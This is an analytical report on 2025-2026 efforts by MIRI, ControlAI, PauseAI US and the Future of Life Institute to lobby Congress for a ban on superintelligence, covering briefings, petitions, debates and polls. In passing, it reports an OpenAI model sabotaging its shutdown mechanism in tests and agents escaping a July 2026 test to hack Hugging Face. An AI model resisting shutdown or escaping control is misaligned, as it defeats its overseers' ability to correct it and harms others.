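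MIRI had misjudged an audience before, when Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data center by airstrike. A member of MIRI's communications staff later said that the institute had not anticipated the reaction and was willing to call the wording a mistake. Green-Lowe, who had found that meetings ended soon after a ban came up, would probably have expected congressional offices to receive the book badly.

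The opposite view is that Congress had heard too little of the real argument. Before the book came out, Soares wrote that the time was right to tell the truth about the danger. A reader who supported MIRI's change of strategy had thought policymakers knew about AI and biological weapons but had rarely heard a clear explanation of how people could lose control of AI. Green-Lowe's meetings with staffers partly support this. Sanders's response shows that at least one senator would listen to the whole argument and propose a ban himself.

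MIRI was less prepared for what a persuaded member might ask next. In December 2025 it said its researchers were only beginning to turn general plans into specific steps, and its open questions included what Congress could pass immediately to monitor AI chips. A treaty would give most members little to do, because the president negotiates treaties, the Senate votes on whether to approve them, and the House has no vote. Unlike the Center for AI Policy, which had a complete bill without a sponsor, MIRI had no bill to accompany its best-selling book.

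In 2026 MIRI expanded its communications staff from five people to 13 and started AI StopWatch, a daily news service that covers jobs, privacy and robots as well as the risk of extinction. MIRI hopes that readers who come for the other subjects will be more willing to consider its views on that risk.

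## ControlAI's briefings and the constituent campaigns

ControlAI, like MIRI, wants a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, but it explained the danger to lawmakers in individual meetings rather than in a book. It developed its method in Britain, where it started in December 2024 with no political contacts. Its staff tried to meet every lawmaker, stated the risk of extinction plainly, asked for a public position, and published the names of those who agreed. This only works if lawmakers attend the meetings themselves and are willing to take a position publicly. British lawmakers often did both, but when ControlAI brought the method to Washington in mid-2025, it mostly met staffers.

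### What ControlAI learned in Britain

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI's policy adviser García Martínez (2025) described her meetings with more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She began by looking for politicians already interested in AI, but that was slow, so she started writing to others without an introduction. More of them agreed to meet than she expected. She kept writing to people who didn't answer, and at the end of a meeting she tried to ask which colleague to see next.

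She estimated that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks such as help with a speech. One staffer told her it was only good for chicken recipes. A member of the House of Commons typically has three to five staffers, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so hardly any office had someone who could study AI. Many parliamentarians welcomed having 45 minutes to ask basic questions.

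García Martínez opened by showing the 2023 statement on extinction risk and pointing out its signers, who included the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies. If she had begun with her own claim that AI could cause extinction, she would have had to prove it on the spot, because her listeners didn't know her. She then explained why the signers were worried, using phrases that a politician could repeat later, such as "AI is grown, not built." Some parliamentarians suspected that the executives were exaggerating to attract investors. She answered that Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares. Relying on authority is reasonable when a listener has no time to judge the technical argument, but a lawmaker persuaded this way may waver after meeting an equally eminent expert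 who disagrees.

She did not trust compliments and looked for actions, such as an introduction to a colleague or support for the campaign. About one in three of the lawmakers she met supported the campaign publicly, although she had been told at the start that none would accept such strong wording. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* shows supporters' names and faces, which presumably reassures other lawmakers that signing is safe. The list passed 100 names in December 2025, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*. It included Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne, a former defense secretary. By March 2026 the list had passed 110.

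### An evaluation by ControlAI's allies

In May 2026, lgonza (2026) and a co-author published an evaluation of the British campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people debate how to do the most good with their money and time. The evaluation was not independent, because both belong to the Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on the draft. They disclosed all this. Much of their data came from ControlAI.

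The evaluation compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, mostly on climate, Europe and foreign affairs. ControlAI had 125 supporters after 16 months, or about 94 a year. Roughly three people worked on Parliament, so that is about 31 a year per person. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 members of Parliament in about a year with three to five people, and it had political insiders and much of the press on its side. The evaluation concluded from such figures that direct briefings won more endorsements per employee than other methods.

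Its own table doesn't fully support this. Zero Hour, a small climate group, gained 246 supporters in about five and a half years with one or two people working on Parliament. That is 22 to 45 per person per year, so Zero Hour may have been more efficient than ControlAI. The endorsements also differed in kind. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask mostly collected signatures on a parliamentary motion, which was easy for a politician to sign, but the campaign ended in a binding climate law.

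About 48.5 percent of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign, which is the evaluation's best figure for the effect of the briefings. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings. If nearly all of them were first meetings with a single politician, briefings led to about 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so came by email or some other route. A signature soon after a meeting, on a subject the politician had never mentioned in public, is fairly good evidence that the meeting caused it. The evaluation found only one sitting legislator anywhere, Rep. Ted Lieu of California, who had signed a statement on extinction from AI before the campaign began. But politicians who accept an invitation to discuss AI risk are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore it, so the share who sign would likely fall as ControlAI worked through the rest of Parliament.

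The evaluation acknowledged that gathering signatures is not the same as changing policy. The campaign's most concrete result so far was an amendment to a cybersecurity bill in March 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's input. The amendment would let the government order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The House of Commons had not yet considered it when the evaluation appeared.

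### Counting the Washington briefings

ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 people in its US work and given over 100 briefings. Both totals can be right, because a briefing can include several people and the same person can be briefed more than once. Neither total shows how many offices ControlAI reached. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, who posts on LessWrong as Andrea, put that number at more than 90 in March 2026 (Andrea, 2026).

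According to the evaluation, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees. The 18 members, whom ControlAI has not named, were about 3 percent of Congress and fewer than one in five of the people it briefed.

None of these totals stops at the end of 2025. If ControlAI started in July and worked at a steady pace for nine months, it would have reached about 60 offices and 12 members by December. The true figures are probably lower, because a new operation needs time to get its first appointments.

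ControlAI met with 90 offices in nine months, or about 100 a year for each employee. The Center for AI Policy held 406 meetings over two years, also about 100 a year for each of its two experienced lobbyists, although it often met with the same office more than once. ControlAI could therefore get first meetings about as easily while openly asking for a prohibition as the Center for AI Policy could while asking for audits. Green-Lowe's warning about bans was about whether an office would invite a group back. ControlAI has not said how many offices invited it back, so its figures can't show whether he was wrong.

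### Why no American list appeared

ControlAI published no list of American supporters in 2025. In June 2026, the page about its US work still had no such list and gave no reason for its absence.

The simplest explanation is that too few members had heard the request. Members of Congress have far more aides than British parliamentarians, and those aides take most of the meetings with outside groups, but an aide can't sign a public statement for a senator. Even if ControlAI asked all 18 members it met, the British rates of one in three or one in two would have produced between six and nine signatures. In Canada, a single ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in roughly nine months, more than five times as many as the group's slightly larger staff met in Washington.

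ControlAI also asks for more in Washington than in Britain. In its British statement, it calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems," which it presents as something the government has already promised. In the US it wants a global prohibition, and the administration was trying to remove rules. But the size of the request can't be the whole explanation. In its *Campaign Statement* for Canada, ControlAI asks the government to negotiate an international regime to prohibit superintelligence, and the named supporters include senators and members of several parties, one of whom signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois's members of Parliament. Canadian politicians who sign don't have to worry about damaging their country's largest AI companies, or about a super PAC like Leading the Future.

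By April 2026, advocates in Washington were showing congressional offices a graphic of statements that members of both parties had made about the danger from AI, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an account by someone from MIRI who had worked on its book. A nervous aide can see from the graphic that other members have spoken about the danger, but it doesn't show that those members support a prohibition or that anyone persuaded them.

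Some members have since taken public positions of their own. Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence, which MeriTalk reported in September 2026, is close to what ControlAI asks for, though neither man is known to be among the 18 it briefed. In the July announcement of Lieu and Moran's shutdown bill, Rep. Lieu's office quoted Connor Leahy, who runs ControlAI's American work, calling the bill "a great step in the right direction" and saying that more was needed to address the risk of extinction. Lieu had signed the extinction statement in 2023 and Moran had asked about automated AI research in June 2025, so both were concerned about advanced AI before ControlAI could have had much effect on them.

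### Messages from constituents

ControlAI also gives people online tools for writing to politicians. It says they have sent over 195,000 messages to elected officials in support of laws against superintelligence. The number of people who wrote is much smaller. An earlier count, up to January 2026, was 160,000 messages from 30,000 people in the US and Britain, or about five each. An American who writes twice to both senators and their representative sends six messages.

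Americans probably sent most of the messages, because British subscribers had sent only a little over 10,000 by May 2026. If all 195,000 messages had gone to Congress, each member would have received about 365, or one a day for a year. A congressional office would notice that many letters if they arrived in the week before a vote, but could easily overlook them if they were spread over a year with no bill to vote on.

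PauseAI US uses a similar tool, described in a notice for its *Grassroots action workshop*. The supporter enters a few personal details, and software called Muster identifies the right senators and representative and drafts an email, which the supporter can edit or send as is. For phone calls, the system rings the supporter and connects them to the three Washington offices in turn, with a suggested script. This convenience brings in more people, but it also removes the effort by which an office could have judged how much a constituent cares.

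Surveys of congressional staff by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises members' offices, have consistently found that a visit or an individually written message does more to sway an undecided member than a form letter. But in a field experiment published in 2009, the political scientist Daniel Bergan found that an email campaign made New Hampshire legislators more likely to vote for smoke-free workplaces. That campaign concerned a bill the legislators would vote on, while most people writing to Congress about superintelligence in 2025 had no such bill to point to.

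ControlAI's British results also favor personal contact. The evaluation estimated that the 10,000 emails led directly to five to ten signatures, which means at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature. But emails cost the group very little once the tool exists, and some may have helped it get a meeting, an effect the estimate would not count.

In 2026 ControlAI wrote the text for 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a page that helps people phone Congress. Callers using the script ask their representative to cosponsor Lieu and Moran's bill, H.R. 9917. This request suits a phone campaign better than a general warning about superintelligence, because an office can grant it immediately and the caller can check whether it did.

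### PauseAI US's calls and visits

PauseAI US relies on constituents more than any of the other groups do. Its organizing director, De Simone, previously worked on state environmental campaigns, where he met about 60 legislative offices and helped pass a clean energy law in Massachusetts and protections for pollinators in California. By about the end of 2024, he had spoken to 16 congressional offices. By October 2026, PauseAI US counted 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails, but it gives no separate total for 2025. Many of those meetings must have been with staff, since the ones it arranged for volunteers in 2026 mostly were.

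The clearest figures for 2025 are for phone calls. By late July the group's supporters had reported over 1,000 calls to their representatives, including 500 against the moratorium on state AI laws. The real number was higher, because callers had to record their own calls on an online form. The group was trying to raise $10,000 for two years of Muster to make calling and counting easier. PauseAI US (2025) had also asked people in May to send written comments for the official record of the House committee's work on the budget bill. PauseAI (2025), an international organization largely separate from the American one, mentioned its volunteers' messages to senators when it reported the 99 to 1 vote.

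Five hundred calls over several weeks were a small part of that fight. Even if they had all gone to senators, they would have averaged five per senator. Mike Davis, the conservative lawyer, said his campaign produced 9,000 contacts with senators in one day.

The group did not hold its first large lobbying event in Washington, PauseCon, until April 2026. De Simone arranged meetings with congressional staffers for at least 60 people, some from as far away as Idaho and Alaska. After a day of training, the volunteers asked each office to support a global treaty halting the most advanced AI and to publicly acknowledge the risk of extinction. They also made a more moderate request, that offices support Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and asked members of the foreign affairs and commerce committees for hearings.

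Members were hard to reach even with an appointment, according to the MIRI employee's account. De Simone and the employee went to see Rep. Veronica Escobar, a Texas Democrat, but a vote delayed her and she could only drop in to say hello, so they gave their talk to her staff. Nobody in Senator Cory Booker's office was free, so a group from New Jersey left with a contact for later. Staffers in other offices asked good questions, including how soon the volunteers expected superintelligence. The employee thought the meetings had made progress but admitted they were hard to judge.

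Leahy also spoke at the training. He told volunteers about a famously rude staffer who had asked whether they were "the idiots who want China to win." Leahy answered that stopping alone would obviously be dumb, and that the US should negotiate with China as it had with the Soviet Union. The staffer reportedly replied, "huh." Leahy also advised saying "multilateral agreement" rather than "treaty," because a treaty needs the Senate's approval. The employee thought this was good advice for a policy expert but unnecessary for a constituent, who could say "treaty."

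PauseAI US told its volunteers to treat the visits as a beginning. One local organizer said he had contacted his representative's office for weeks until it "got on board," though it is unclear from the account what the office agreed to do. Another volunteer, who wrote *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives*, founded a coalition in Pittsburgh and built a continuing relationship with one House member's staff by working two to six hours a week. A constituent can do this with fewer resources than a Washington group, and has a vote that the member wants.

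### One volunteer's briefing papers

*Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026) contains the papers Torres prepared for meetings with congressional offices in Washington, using material from ControlAI and PauseAI. The papers date from April 2026 and show what an aide might have heard from a well-prepared volunteer.

Torres's *Meeting Cheat Sheet* divides a half-hour visit into five parts. The volunteer spends two minutes on introductions, then five on who is worried, showing the list of people who signed the extinction statement. The next seven minutes cover how developers train AI and why nobody can guarantee its safety. The volunteer then spends eight minutes on possible solutions and leaves the last eight for questions and requests. The order closely follows García Martínez's. Torres advises volunteers to admit when they don't know something, to notice what the staffer writes down,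 and not to "lead with doom."

His four-page *AI Safety Briefing* (2026) is for the staffer to keep. It starts with poll results and quotations from AI executives, then covers recent advances and alarming behavior in tests. In one test, an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. The briefing says that a restaurant owner has more legal obligations than an AI developer, and makes the same point with a table of things that the government regulates, including children's toys and dog food.

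The last page asks the office to do three things:

1. Request a classified briefing on AI from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and a policy briefing from ControlAI.
2. Direct the Defense and Homeland Security departments to treat the development of superintelligence as a national security threat, and to prohibit the most dangerous capabilities under their existing powers.
3. Support a treaty prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe, with an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy and controls on the supply of AI chips.

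A single office could easily act on the first request and could express support for the third. The second is less realistic because one member can't give orders to a department, and the paper cites no law that would let either department stop a private company from training a model. Torres chose these agencies because they could act faster than a new regulator and have no duty to promote the AI industry. He is probably right about speed, but the Pentagon wants advanced AI for its own use, so it is unlikely to be neutral about whether companies should build it.

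A well-informed aide could rebut some of the suggested answers. The cheat sheet's answer to the objection that experts disagree is that their estimates of the risk run from 10 to 50 percent, so "even the floor is 10%." But some prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, put the risk far lower. The cheat sheet's advice is also credited to "140+ congressional briefings" by ControlAI's Leticia, evidently García Martínez. Most or all of those briefings were probably in Britain, since her job was to brief British politicians.

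## The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence in Congress

While ControlAI was asking lawmakers for their signatures one at a time, the Future of Life Institute was collecting signatures from scientists, celebrities and retired officials. On October 22, 2025, it published the Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signers included Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. No sitting member of Congress appears to have signed, endorsed, quoted or criticized the statement that year. In 2026, some of the people behind it spoke to senators at the invitation of Bernie Sanders.

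### The wording and the signers

The 30-word Statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. The Statement does not specify who would judge whether these conditions had been met, or whether the prohibition would apply in one country or everywhere.

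The statement's preamble uses the term superintelligence for AI that far surpasses people on "essentially all cognitive tasks," as O'Brien (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which its website now dates to March 2026, sets a lower threshold, requiring only that AI outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks." The difference would matter in a law because an AI system could meet the lower threshold years before the higher one.

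The institute wanted signers whom politicians of both parties would recognize. According to O'Brien, it included Bannon and another conservative broadcaster, Glenn Beck, to try to appeal to Trump's supporters while the president's staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and Adm. Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, also signed. The religious signers included two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley gave the list scientific credibility.

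Two of the signers had already spoken about the subject to Washington audiences. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists had discussed MIRI's book with Nate Soares the month before. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network had asked a House committee in June for a testing program and a narrow dialogue with China. The statement's call for prohibition went further than his testimony.

Seven former members of Congress from both parties also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, which doesn't name them. Former members can still get meetings with old colleagues, as Chris Stewart did for the AI Policy Network, but they no longer vote on bills or face reelection.

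The statement gained signatures quickly at first. It had more than 800 at its release, according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence*, and the Future of Life Institute announced over 15,000 that evening. By about the end of October, some ten days after the release, it had almost 65,000, nearly half of the 134,015 that the institute listed by June 2026. Many signers were not American, but even if all of them had been, they would have averaged only about 300 per House district.

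The institute's 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and drew more than 33,000 signatures. No major company paused, and the letter's most prominent signer, Elon Musk, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

### No known response from sitting members

The best evidence that no sitting member signed is that the institute advertised seven former members and would hardly have left out a current one. Reporters also mentioned the British and European parliamentarians who signed. In September 2026, Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek a ban, which it would have had little reason to do if a well-known senator had endorsed the Statement eleven months earlier.

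This evidence is weaker on whether any member of Congress quoted or criticized the Statement, since a member could have done so in a floor speech, a hearing or a press release without reporters noticing. But a public endorsement of a prohibition would have been unusual enough to make news, and no such news appeared.

Congress was distracted by a federal government shutdown when the Statement came out. The shutdown began on October 1 because Congress had not agreed on spending, and it lasted until November 12. The House held no votes between September 19 and November 12, so most representatives were at home in their districts. The Senate was in Washington, voting repeatedly on bills to end the shutdown.

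The shutdown probably doesn't explain the silence, since members can sign a statement from anywhere and some senators were working on AI at the time. On November 6, with the government still closed, Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, led a group of colleagues in introducing a resolution in favor of American dominance in AI. In his office's *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America’s artificial intelligence dominance* (2025), Coons said that US prosperity and safety "rests on our ability to win the AI race." The statement on superintelligence had been released two weeks earlier, and a senator who agreed with Coons would have had trouble supporting the prohibition it called for.

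Axios overstated the change when it wrote at the time that AI "doomers" had lost their foothold with US policymakers, given the questions members had asked at the June hearing. But those members mostly wanted testing or a faster race with China. Even Rep. Brad Sherman thought a pause was unlikely and preferred to fund research.

The request was also harder to accept than earlier ones. Rep. Ted Lieu signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, the *Statement on AI Risk*, which doesn't ask governments for any particular policy. A member could sign it and still support almost any bill, or none. Signing the 2025 Statement would have committed a member to a prohibition that the White House and the largest AI companies opposed. It is unclear whether the institute asked any sitting members to sign.

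### The White House and the companies

Max Tegmark, the institute's president and a professor at MIT, told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers but didn't expect them to sign. None of the best-known ones did. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* reported that the Statement's website carried comments from several people who had declined to join, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Musk, as well as David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Quoting such remarks was a clever way to show that the danger was not a fringe idea, but it may have made the list of supporters look longer to a hurried reader.

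Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the statement as individuals. The Associated Press, Axios, Gizmodo and Semafor reports on its release include no reply from the companies or the White House. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) contrasted Trump's enthusiasm for AI with the growing unease of supporters such as Bannon.

Tegmark said he wanted to stigmatize the race to superintelligence until "the U.S. government just steps in." The Statement had not achieved this by the end of 2025, as the administration's next major step on AI was the December order against state AI laws.

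### The dispute over a ban

The most detailed criticism came from Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's AI Action Plan before joining the Foundation for American Innovation. Ball and others complained online that the Statement gave no details of how to carry out a moratorium, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. That is a reasonable defense of a public statement, but it would not help a congressional aide draft a bill. Ball also testified before a House subcommittee on foreign affairs late that year.

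Later in 2025, Ball and Tegmark argued about the Statement in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, an online debate. Ball first argued that a law banning superintelligence would have to define it, and that any workable definition would also ban systems people wanted. He described a future AI that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, sped up several sciences and reasoned about law better than any human. He expected such a system by about 2030 and didn't think it would necessarily be dangerous.

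His second objection was that a ban could concentrate power. He said researchers can't learn whether a superintelligent system is safe by speculating about it, so somebody would have to build at least large parts of one under controlled conditions. If the law forbade everyone else from doing so, the authorized group would have a monopoly, perhaps as a "global governmental cartel."

Tegmark answered that Congress wouldn't need to define superintelligence. He proposed an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which would list the harms society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. A company would have to convince independent experts that its system was unlikely to cause these harms. He compared this to nuclear power, saying a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start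 building. Any company could get approval, which partly answers the objection about monopoly, although only the richest might afford the tests.

Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. He said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The usual estimate is about 10,000 babies worldwide. Few of them were in the United States because the FDA had withheld approval, which supports his argument better than the figure he gave.

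Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system rather than a ban. He didn't rule out such regulation forever, but he doubted that it would stay focused on catastrophes. Aviation regulators can check a jet engine against precise technical standards, but a general AI system can do almost anything, so its regulator would need very broad powers. He predicted that industries and workers threatened by AI would press the regulator to block useful products, for example by requiring proof that a model would not cause job losses. The moratorium fight gives this prediction some support, because the senators who wanted to keep AI regulation talked about children, musicians and jobs, and they would probably want any licensing law to address the same concerns.

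Ball preferred to let courts handle most harms through lawsuits, and to develop formal standards from experience over a decade or more. When he mentioned that a company could be sued, Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball conceded that lawsuits can't deal with the most extreme risks. For those he favored controls on physical bottlenecks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, because regulating software is very hard. But advanced AI also depends on a physical bottleneck, the specialized chips that MIRI's draft treaty would track.

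Ball also doubted that companies would release a model that seemed capable of overthrowing the government. But OpenAI had not released the agents that escaped from a test in July 2026 and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, so neither caution about releases nor an FDA-style rule covering only products going on sale would have prevented the attack. Tegmark's agency would have to supervise development and testing as well, which is closer to what the Statement asks for.

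Russell defended the Statement differently in the press release. He wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. This fits the first condition, since developers could proceed once scientists agreed they could do so safely. It doesn't fit the second, because a system that every scientist considered safe would stay illegal if the public didn't want it. Tegmark said in the same press release that experts "want to ban it." An aide comparing the two remarks could reasonably wonder whether the institute wanted an unusually strict safety law or a ban that could be lifted.

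The objection most likely to matter to members of Congress was about China. Ball called AI a national security priority and said that slowing down while others did not would be a very large disadvantage. He also doubted that governments could reach the international agreement a ban would require. Beall had given the usual answer in June, when he wrote that no country could win a race to build something nobody could control. But members who believe that control is difficult but possible will still want their own country to build superintelligence first, and the Statement contains no plan for stopping anyone else from building it.

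### Work with the Federation of American Scientists

The institute also lobbied Congress through the law firm Dentons, and Tegmark said in the debate that he had spoken to many people "on the Hill." He complained that many of them thought the only choice was between more AI and less, whereas he wanted powerful tools for medicine and science without superintelligence.

It also paid for expertise that a defense-minded office might find easier to use. From at least mid-2025, it supported a project at the Federation of American Scientists on how AI could worsen other global dangers. The project produced workshop memos on the command and control of nuclear weapons in June 2025, on military uses of AI in December, and on biological weapons, cybersecurity and artificial general intelligence in January 2026.

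This work led to a forum on Capitol Hill on May 20, 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI & Global Risk Capitol Hill Forum* (2026) lists two Republican representatives among the participants: Don Bacon of Nebraska, a retired Air Force general, and Rich McCormick of Georgia, who had helped introduce the 2024 bill on synthetic DNA. It also lists Beall and the institute's Hamza Chaudhry. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who had signed the Statement, was to receive an award for advocacy, and Chris Meserole, who runs an association of leading AI companies, was to receive one for industry.

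The announcement doesn't show who attended. The organizers also applied the Chatham House Rule, which lets attendees repeat what was said but not reveal who said it, so outsiders can't easily find out what either representative thought. The forum looks like a better way to reach Republicans than the Statement was, because they could discuss nuclear, biological and cyber dangers there without endorsing a prohibition. For the same reason, a congressman's attendance would be weak evidence of his view of superintelligence.

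In February 2026 the institute also announced Protect What's Human, a nationwide advertising and advocacy campaign with a budget of several million dollars. The campaign sought safety rules in Congress and the states.

### Sanders's forum and letter

Sanders did the most in 2026 to bring the people behind the Statement before Congress, but he argued from other documents. Tegmark was a panelist at the forum on AI's existential threat that Sanders held in late April with Chinese and American researchers. Sanders cited the 2023 statement on extinction there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. The 2023 statement was probably more useful to him than the 2025 one because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed it.

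All four panelists agreed that warnings such as Hinton's, that AI has a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity, were not exaggerated. Most of the audience were congressional staffers and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft. Sanders also answered the objection about China by calling for the US and China to work together. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) described this as a break with both parties' approach. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized Sanders before the event for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI."

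On August 10, Sanders asked Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to pause AI development. His letter (Sanders 2026) quoted Bengio on the recent escapes of AI models and reminded each company of its promise to stop if its systems became too dangerous. It didn't mention the Statement. The companies' promises gave him a stronger argument than the Statement would have, because the executives could not easily dismiss them as the opinions of celebrities.

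### The September briefing for senators

On September 9, Sanders invited his colleagues to a private, bipartisan briefing a week later. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that his letter called for "SERIOUS discussions" in Congress and cited a widely read post by Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, thought neither company was taking the dangers seriously and suggested a pause.

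Sanders chose three speakers for the one-hour session on September 16: Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Hinton had signed the Statement and Tegmark's institute had organized it. Cotra could describe a real incident of AI agents escaping their developers' control, which no advocate could have done in October 2025.

No AI company was due to speak. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* contrasted this with the Senate's AI forums in 2023, where technology executives discussed which rules they could accept. The lack of cameras may have made it easier for senators to ask basic questions, but it also left no public record of who attended or what they asked.

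Accounts from afterward give little detail. Hinton said as he left that Congress had perhaps a year to set limits, according to Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a report on HuffPost's Greek site. An AI-generated summary attached to the article adds that Hinton proposed a law requiring shutoff mechanisms in advanced models, and that Senator Rand Paul objected over its possible effect on innovation. Such summaries can be wrong, and this one doesn't make clear whether Paul objected in the briefing. If he did, at least one Republican attended and argued. Paul had opposed the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, so his objection would also show that a senator's vote on the moratorium revealed little about their willingness to regulate AI.

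Tegmark was pleased, saying that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*), and he again asked for an "FDA for AI." He had an obvious interest in claiming progress, and the Hugging Face attack and the warnings from inside the companies had given senators reasons to listen that had nothing to do with his institute.

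Sanders announced his proposal to ban superintelligence on September 3, before the briefing. He and Rep. Greg Casar unveiled the bill on September 23, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Sanders had called for a permanent ban, which is stricter than the Statement because it would remain even if scientists and the public changed their minds. Semafor reported before the briefing that Ted Cruz was negotiating a narrower bill, on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, with Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune.

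## Opinion polls as a lobbying tool

The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence alongside an opinion poll, so it could claim that ordinary Americans agreed with its famous signers. Other groups also used polls this way. A poll can offer a member of Congress evidence that voters already hold the position a group wants the member to take, which makes the position look safe. This is useful to a small nonprofit, which can't give the member campaign money or pay for advertisements to answer a super PAC's attacks.

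Congressional offices have little to compare such figures with. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, note that staffers, especially in the House, can't regularly poll their own constituents. They judge opinion from letters, meetings, town halls, local news and interest groups' polls. In 2025 those polls usually showed large majorities for regulating AI, but the size of the majority depended heavily on the answers the pollster offered, and few questions measured how much voters cared.

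### The Future of Life Institute's 64 percent

The firm Bryson Gillette conducted the institute's poll, surveying 2,000 adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Advocates most often repeated the figure of 64 percent. Accounts of the poll differ on what that 64 percent supported, because two different questions produced the same number.

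One question asked how companies should develop "superhuman AI." Thirty percent said never, and another 34 percent said only after confirming that people could control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (The Future of Life Institute gives money to Transformer's publisher.) In separate questions, respondents rated several approaches one at a time, and 64 percent supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe. The press release by Hardin reported the first result, and Axios reported the second. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives both.

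The first result fits the Statement fairly well, since it would also allow superintelligence once scientists agreed it was safe. But fewer than a third of adults wanted a permanent ban, and some advocates claimed more than the poll had found. In the press release, Max Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." He was apparently subtracting the 5 percent who wanted companies to develop it "as quickly as possible." According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 16 percent of adults would let superhuman AI go ahead under current conditions. Tegmark's 95 percent therefore includes about 11 percent who would leave it to normal business processes, and everyone who was undecided. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* for volunteers claims 64 percent support for having national security agencies prohibit superintelligence, a proposal that does not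 appear in the pollster's report.

During the survey, respondents also read that many researchers expected superhuman AI to follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that proponents promised "enormous benefits" and that critics warned of "extreme risks." They then rated reasons for and against developing it, and about two-thirds called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to. The description was fairly balanced, and people need some explanation of a technology that doesn't exist yet. But someone who has just been thinking about extinction will probably be more cautious than a voter who hasn't.

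Many respondents also supported conflicting approaches. While 64 percent wanted an immediate pause, 73 percent wanted "slow, heavily regulated" development. Regulation "like software," presumably a much lighter approach, was also more popular than the pause. A member of Congress could cite the survey in support of any of these policies.

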